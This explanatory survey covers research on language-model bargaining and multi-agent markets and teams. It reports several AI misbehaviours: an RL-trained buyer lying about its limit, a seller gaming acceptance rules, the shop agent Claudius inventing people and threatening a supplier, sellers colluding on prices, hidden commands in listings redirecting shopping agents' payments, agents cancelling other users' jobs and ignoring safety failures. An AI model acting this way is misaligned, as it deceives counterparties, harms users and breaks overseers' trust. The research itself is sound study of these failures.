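A price of £55 is below the baker's minimum, so he would be better off keeping the mixer. Economists call accepting such a price individually irrational. If the buyer could pay at most £50, no price would suit them both, and the best outcome would be no deal. Counting agreements is therefore a poor way to measure bargaining skill.

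Delay can also reduce a deal's value, which economists call discounting. If the value falls by a tenth each round, agreeing in round three instead of round one leaves £40 × 0.9 × 0.9 = £32.40 to share.

Both sides have a reason to hide their limits, since the baker would ask for £100 if he knew she would pay it. But secrecy can stop them from finding a better deal. Say she needs the mixer by Saturday and values quick delivery at £15, while delivery costs him £5. Including delivery raises the surplus to £50. At £80 delivered, she gains £35 and he gains £15, so both do better than at £70 without delivery.

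### When a separate program did the planning

Early systems learned some of this from human conversations. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes two landmarks. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues used dialogues between people to train networks to negotiate how to divide a set of items. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and talk to coordinate their plans. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning module that proposed actions.

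Today's models usually have to choose the bargaining strategy as well as the words, so researchers can ask whether a model that learned how bargainers talk also learned how to bargain.

### Almost always a deal, but a slow one

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a rational benchmark. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller, both played by models, had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The benchmark was an equilibrium in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given its beliefs, and both sides learned correctly from each other's offers.

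The models agreed 98.9% of the time and, before discounting for delay, achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. Discounting removed 21% to 34% of the largest possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were supposed to be. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, not an estimate of money lost, because models exchange messages quickly. But the models took longer than the benchmark even though the prompts stated the cost of delay.

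Agreement rates were high, but some of the deals were bad. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.

When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. All the models had the same kind of prompt. These companies probably train on much of the same public text, so the differences may come from post-training, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of the training text.

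Conversation also affected how the buyer and seller split the gains. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini but fell for Google's stronger models. The experiment does not show which words mattered.

### What counts as a good bargain

People judging a negotiation may care about more than the price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced AgoraBench, which has nine market settings. In some, one side may misrepresent the goods, the seller has a monopoly or a bad reputation, or the buyer can pay in instalments. The buyer's score is

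1.01 × (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

\+ 0.88 × (first asking price − price) / (first asking price − seller's cost)

\+ 1.10 × similarity between what the buyer wanted and what she got.

The weights come from 180 people who compared pairs of dialogues. The score predicted their choices better than profit alone (0.80 versus 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5), partly because people often cared more about getting the right item than about paying less for another.

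If the baker first asks £120 for the mixer and settles for £70, the café owner scores about 0.76 + 0.73 + 1.10 = 2.6 out of 3. If he first asks £200 and settles for the same £70, she scores about 2.7. The second term therefore raises a buyer's score just because the seller started with an inflated price.

Oh and colleagues tested five models that are now old. As buyers, the models averaged between 1.04 and 1.38 and closed 70% to 89% of deals. GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the most, another sign that reaching agreement takes little skill.

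As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini offered $480 for a product, then $475, then $450, and finally went back to $480 and agreed. Human buyers normally raise their offers, because lowering an offer takes back a concession. Each of GPT-4o-mini's offers could look reasonable on its own, but the sequence made no sense as a strategy.

In other ways, the models resembled people. When the seller's first price for a camera rose from $520 to $550, three Gemini buyers paid $5 to $15 more on average, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Two of the three paid less when they made the first offer themselves, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more.

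### Knowing what the other side wants

Bargainers who know the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms they care little about in exchange for terms they value more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiating the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities.

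The table shows how well each side did, on a scale where 0 is the point at which it would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did slightly worse, by a margin small enough that it could be due to chance, but the seller clearly gained nothing from the information.

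The models had noticed the list. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers had correctly identified more than 70% of the priorities they mentioned in their written reasoning. But when a model conceded something the other side wanted, it usually made no progress on its own priorities in the same offer. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred type of car or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

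Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Among informed pairs, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The models could describe a sensible exchange, but the two sides' proposals often did not fit together over several turns.

This seems to conflict with the result from the persuasion game, where o3 did well once it could see what the listener knew and valued. But the models and the tasks both differ. The persuader could work out in advance which facts to reveal, while in a car negotiation each concession changes what is worth asking for next.

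The sellers may also have misunderstood why they had the information. An assistant that has a list of what a customer considers critical should normally provide those things. A seller that treats the list this way has recognised the buyer's purpose and adopted it at the expense of the one it was supposed to serve.

### Even trades and generous ones

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency when people and models played the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the human players kept their gains as real money.

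The 216 people tended to propose trading one chip for one chip. Such a trade looks fair and can still be very profitable. Someone who values red chips at 90 cents and blue ones at 20 gains 70 cents by swapping a blue chip for a red one. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and more of their proposals than the people's would have lost the proposer money.

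In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o players still achieved 62% of the largest possible gain, compared with 59% for groups of people. Generosity does not reduce such a group's total gain, because another player receives whatever is given away. Specially programmed agents achieved 74% to 80% across the versions by asking for more than they offered, even though other players often refused.

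Qian and colleagues suggest that the models learned from cooperative dialogues in post-training to avoid friction. But some of the losing proposals could be arithmetic mistakes. The players could not talk, and no group mixed people with models, so the experiment does not show how much a person could gain from a model's generosity.

Conceding doesn't necessarily lead to more deals either. Bergemann and colleagues had five models negotiate prices with one another in 15,000 games. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, kept the smallest share of the surplus (24%) and closed the fewest deals (86%). As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then lowered its price quickly, kept 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of deals.

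The prompts gave all five models advice on opening offers and concessions, so the tournament shows how well they applied a strategy, not whether they would have devised it themselves. Some also conceded too much under pressure. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time.

### Training on the result

Reinforcement learning can reward a bargainer for what it gains instead of for how it sounds. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned to buy products from a copy of itself. For a deal within its budget, its reward was

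(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost),

which would be 30/40, or 0.75, for a mixer at £70. Walking away earned nothing, and offering more than its limit cost a full point. The seller could not agree to a price below its cost.

The table compares the buyer before this training, the same buyer after it, and GPT-5.4, which had no special training in negotiation. All three bargained with the same kind of seller over products that the trained buyer had not seen.

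| | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 73% | 92% | 92% |
| Share of the surplus kept when it made a deal | 24% | 84% | 44% |
| Broke its own limit | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0% |

The buyer improved in stages. At first it opened close to its limit, but it soon learned to open much lower. Then its offers became so low that sellers refused them and many negotiations ended in deadlock. Next it raised its opening offers a little and started closing deals again. Finally, it lowered them once more but kept the seller talking, and it still closed about 90% of deals.

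In one test, the model played a buyer with $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. Before training, it offered $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its full $56. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, told the seller, "I can go no higher," and got the product for $30.

That statement was false, since the buyer had another $26 to spend. The reward had favoured a false statement because of its effect on the seller, whether or not a model's words can count as assertions. This is good evidence that a model can choose words to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that the model wanted a bargain when nobody had asked for one.

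Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion, but they do not separate the effect of the words from that of the prices. A seller might give in just as often to the same offers made without arguments. Replaying the trained buyer's offers without its arguments could test this. The trained buyer also did less well against an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4, closing 75% of deals, but it still earned more than twice the reward of any other buyer tested against that seller.

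### Holding out or closing the deal

The reward determines what a model learns from bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues first fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. In most conditions, this roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models kept when they made a deal. But when the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, it closed only 49% of the available deals, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 99%, and the model's share of the surplus fell back to about where it had started.

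Imitation taught the model to refuse, and reinforcement learning then taught it to agree. With the smaller model as seller, accepted losses in hopeless negotiations with GPT-4.1 fell from 4% to 0.5% after imitation, then rose back to 4% after reinforcement learning. The part of the reward based on the result was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the model had no reason to prefer a refusal to a bad deal. Liu and colleagues penalised offers over the limit, and their buyer almost stopped making them.

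Training can also improve what a model chooses to concede. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that greater selectivity was the most consistent strategic change after post-training on negotiation. The untrained models often gave away too much when they met resistance, while the trained ones protected what they valued most and conceded the rest. The written template failed to produce this kind of exchange in the car negotiations. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ordinary models selling to several buyers at once tended to focus too narrowly on the highest bid so far. Training taught the seller to question the other buyers too, in case one could pay more.

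A better bargainer may simply take more from the other side. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms, then tested them against two buyers they had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. With the standard training settings, the buyers' losses equalled about 90% of what the two largest sellers gained. Tripling the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, reduced the buyers' losses to about half of the sellers' gains, so the rest of those gains came from contracts that were worth more in total.

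Training also changed the sellers' opening messages. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter seller named at least one contract term in its first message in 2% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, it did so in 77%, and the largest seller did so almost every time. Opening with a full set of demands may have anchored the buyers, but another seller improved by a similar amount while doing this in only 21% of negotiations.

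### When the reward ignores the wording

The trained buyer sounds human enough when it talks about a best offer, but more aggressive training can damage a model's language, because a reward based on the contract does little to reinforce good writing. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard learning rate. Its average score rose, but 92% of its messages to the buyer contained fragments of the code it used to submit offers, and 53% began with "I appreciate". At three times the standard rate, 17.5% began that way.

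This seller also learned to attach its own terms when it accepted an offer, which no person would recognise as accepting. During training, the software applied any terms attached to an acceptance, so the seller could close the deal on terms that the buyer had never proposed. This no longer worked in the tests, but the seller still attached terms to 56% of its final acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers.

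"I accept" is useful between people because the other side learns from it which terms both now agree to. The training software rewarded the seller for breaking the link between the phrase and the agreed terms. The extreme setting damaged the seller's language much more than ordinary training did. But even the largest seller, trained at three times the standard rate, began 30% of its messages with the same three words.

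### A third party with no side to take

A model's habit of accommodating the other side makes it a weak seller, but could be useful when it works for both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain by text. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised contract. The new contract replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it.

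People have a reason to be open after they reach a deal. While the price of the mixer is undecided, the café owner should hide that she needs it by Saturday, because the baker could charge her more. Once they have agreed on £70, she can tell a neutral party about the deadline, and that party can propose quick delivery. If the baker tries to use the deadline to raise the price, the café owner can keep the original deal.

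Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and fell in the other two. The model added other terms, such as when to pay, who would handle the transfer and what the seller guaranteed. Every proposal had such terms, compared with 16% of the pairs' original agreements. People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for people who only negotiated.

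An earlier system that offered to improve finished deals had much less success. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement ended up with a better one. That system relied on preferences people had entered as numbers before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves. With a language model, people can describe their interests in ordinary language, and the model can write the new contract for them.

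It is less clear that the revised contracts were better. Yang and Nyarko infer this because both sides accepted them, but they did not measure what the new terms were worth. The instructions also said that people's bonuses would depend on the full agreement, including terms other than price, which gave them a reason to accept a more detailed contract. And the comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction could have come from the attention of being interviewed.

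Almost any domain sale includes payment dates and transfer arrangements, so the model could have suggested many of the terms without learning anything about these particular people. Comparing its proposals with ones written without the interviews would show how much it used what they told it.

### What bargainers leave out of the record

The reward in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was only a number, so the trained buyer must have drawn its phrases, and probably the idea of a final offer, from what it had learned earlier. Human text has plenty of both, along with advice on when to use them, which is probably why a model can talk like a bargainer before anyone trains it to bargain.

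But much of what makes a bargaining move good or bad is missing from the conversation. If the café owner says that £70 is all she has, a transcript records her claim but not the £100 she was willing to pay, which she deliberately hid. A model that learns from the transcript cannot easily tell a bluff from an honest limit, or see how much more the baker could have got. Novels, memoirs and business textbooks sometimes reveal what a bargainer was hiding, but they cover few ordinary cases.

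Training a model to predict text also doesn't reward it for the outcome of a bargain. It rewards correct predictions equally whether the baker in the text sells too cheaply or holds out for a higher price. Reinforcement learning supplied the missing limits and made the model's reward depend on the price.

The readiness to concede may come from post-training rather than from human text. Qian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both suspect post-training that rewards agreeable answers. The "untrained" bargainers in the reinforcement learning experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Tabacof and Joglekar had already been post-trained as assistants, so their results cannot show how a model would bargain after learning from human text alone. A fairer test would be to give a base model the first half of many human negotiations, with each side's limit included, and check whether the bargainers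 in its continuations concede sooner than the real ones did.

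## Agents at work in shops, markets and teams

An agent at work may deal with the same people for weeks and has to decide for itself which requests to grant, whereas a bargaining game ends after a few messages and researchers fix each side's goal in advance. Some of the evidence comes from field trials with real customers and goods, but most comes from simulations. In either setting, an agent's odd behavior may come from repeating what people do in its training text, from post-training, or from the task itself.

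### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

In a field trial in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff, over the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

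Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked Claudius into offering many discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That could explain the discounts, but not all of Claudius's mistakes. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent too eager to please would have ordered the drink. Claudius lost money on metal cubes simply because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

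For a second phase later that year, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a display of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. *Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that weekly losses largely disappeared and that the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. But the model, tools and instructions all changed, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

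Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, unsurprisingly, had the same weakness.

Claudius still misunderstood what people were doing with words. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for it, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Naming and appointing are both declarations in Searle's scheme, and Claudius mistook the choice of a name for an appointment.

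The leniency continued after the agents could see their costs, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Helpfulness training is a plausible cause, but a person running a shop for colleagues might also give in to them, and the model could have learned this from the many examples in human text. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same customer messages to human shopkeepers and to copies of one model saved before and after post-training. If the copy from before post-training conceded about as often as the people did, and the later copy conceded much more, post-training would be the more likely cause.

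### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke.

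Human text is the better explanation here. The address comes from a cartoon, and there is no obvious reason for anyone to reward an assistant for claiming to own a tie. Marks and colleagues cite the episode as an example of a model simulating the Assistant as a literal human. Human text explains what Claudius said better than why it started saying it that day, and Anthropic does not know why it started.

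The set-up may have contributed to such claims. The prompt described Claudius as a digital agent but also gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". Running many long simulations with and without these details would show whether these details make them more common.

### Trading on behalf of staff

In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade. The agents then posted advertisements and haggled without consulting the employees again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of this market. In one, a field trial, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods. The other three were simulations using the same people's belongings and wishes.

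Every agent in the real market used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, so the evidence on whether stronger models get better terms comes mainly from two of the simulated markets. In those, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the average difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

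The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, on a scale where 4 meant even. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on what sellers received after adjusting for higher asking prices.

The bike buyer had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent did so throughout, wiping away a tear as it asked for a lower price. But its first advertisement had said that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful bargainer would have kept secret. It produced the form of a hard-luck story while giving away information that the seller could use against it.

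Another agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy since moving to a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human interacting online, much as Claudius may have been. In ordinary messages, an excuse like this keeps the other person's goodwill, so it suited the situation even though it was false.

Opus and Haiku differ in size and probably in both pretraining and post-training, so we can't tell from the price gap where bargaining skill comes from. Researchers could narrow this down by having base and post-trained versions of each model trade the same items. If base Opus already did better than base Haiku, post-training could not be the only source of Opus's lead.

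### Fake awards and first offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a less friendly market than the one in *Project Deal*. Agents shopped on behalf of invented customers, choosing among invented restaurants and building contractors. Some sellers advertised fake awards, made false claims of many satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid instructions in their descriptions for the shopping agent to choose them.

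The manipulation tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often redirected all of their payments. Fake awards and popularity claims worked especially well on the two small models.

These tactics may work for different reasons. Awards and popularity influence people, so a model could learn from reviews and advertisements to treat them as reasons to buy. But few people would obey a command printed on a menu, so the hidden commands probably exploit training to follow instructions. If so, base models should be about as responsive as their post-trained versions to fake awards, but less responsive to hidden commands.

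The order of offers mattered more than most of the sales tactics. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in search results, the strongest models chose each about equally often. But when businesses sent offers one after another, the models accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. A seller could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its product.

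Bansal and colleagues think the preference for the first offer is unlikely to be merely an artifact of training, because every model showed it. However, developers had trained all of these models to complete tasks for users, so the preference could be a shared effect of post-training. It doesn't seem to be a general preference for whatever comes first, since the strongest models ignored the order of the search results. The agents may have accepted the first offer because it let them finish the job. Researchers could test this by delivering all three offers at once, in random order. If the preference disappeared, the cause would be how the offers arrived, and researchers could then check whether base models and people were as quick to accept when offers came one at a time.

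Agents can also cooperate against their customers. In one simulation in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's prices through the public listings when they didn't. They could have learned this from accounts of human cartels, but they could also have done it because avoiding a price war is profitable. It would be useful to run the same test on a simple learning program that had never read any text. If it also came to match prices, the rewards alone could explain the result.

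### When safety is nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams in simulated projects, using five Claude models. In one project, they had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, it had to treat at least 27 people, so even a perfect program would cost

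(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams of one manager and eight programmers generally wrote programs that missed more cases than those written by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower, compared with 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a new team.

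Another Claude model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Agents that noticed the problem sometimes said fixing it was someone else's job, argued that it did not need fixing or ignored it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The classic study, by Darley and Latané in 1968, was about people who witness an emergency when others could also help.

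The table shows how much safer the programs were than an ordinary team's, averaged over the five models. Safety is the share of cases caught in the sepsis task, and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the news task. The last column shows how much of the sepsis gain disappears after allowing for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| | Sepsis gain (points) | News gain (points) | Share of sepsis gain explained |
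|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document probably helped by making each agent more cautious, since it did not make them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or telling them all to report concerns to the manager.

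Diffusion of responsibility accounts for only 16% of the gap between a single agent and a team in the news results, compared with 84% on sepsis. Even the sepsis figure does not prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues observed who tested and fixed things rather than assigning those tasks at random.

The agents' resemblance to bystanders is also weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because a programmer agent that stays within its assigned part of the project is following instructions, as post-training taught it to. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an agent that exceeds its instructions can be dangerous too. The safety lead's success fits both explanations, since bystanders are more likely to act when they are singled out, and an agent given a wider job has instructions to fix the whole system.

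A better test would keep an agent's assignment the same and change only what it believes about its colleagues. For example, an agent might write one part of the sepsis program and see that the finished program misses some patients. In one version, it believes eight other agents have seen the same results, and in the other, it believes no one else has. If it stays silent equally often in both, the narrow assignment is more likely the cause of its silence. If it speaks up more when it thinks no one else has seen the results, it is behaving like a bystander. Testing the model before and after post-training could then show when it learned to do this.

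Anthropic also found that groups of agents, like human groups, can fail to use facts that only one member knows. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. But the agents could fail just because shared facts come up more often in the discussion. Giving a single agent all the facts, with the shared ones repeated four times, would test whether repetition alone causes the failure.

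### Separate users, one resource

The programmers in those teams worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated agents that each served a different user but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents could message each other but achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

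As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This looks like diffusion of responsibility again, but the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets. A fairer test would add agents while keeping each one's job and share of the budget the same. GPT and Qwen agents instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this.

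In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine booking. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the 84.3% the coordinator achieved without those instructions. The agents were evidently able to do the job, so their original failures came at least partly from how they understood it.

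The clearest effect of the task came from group orders, such as a shared food delivery. One user in each order had a particular request, and about twice as many coordinators as teams honoured it. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's context before it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with Opus 5 teams. The teams honoured 46% of the requests when nothing was changed and 73% when the agent had to read its messages before paying. When an agent had not seen the request before ordering, its failure to honour it needs no explanation based on what models learn from human text. But agents that had the request in context also failed to honour it about a third of the time or more.

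Identical agents have another difficulty that people rarely face. In a simulation in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same prompt each had to choose between two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. If every agent reasons that A is better and chooses it, the group completes only six jobs and leaves B idle. If each agent independently chooses A with a probability of 0.81, the group completes 7.29 jobs on average, so it does better when its members are less predictable.

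Nine people would probably vary more without trying, because they have different habits and information. By contrast, when Anthropic had 30 agents build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Post-training may add to this similarity by narrowing the range of a model's answers. Repeating the two-service experiment with nine copies of a base model, nine copies of its post-trained version and nine different models would show how much of the problem comes from post-training and how much from using copies of one model.
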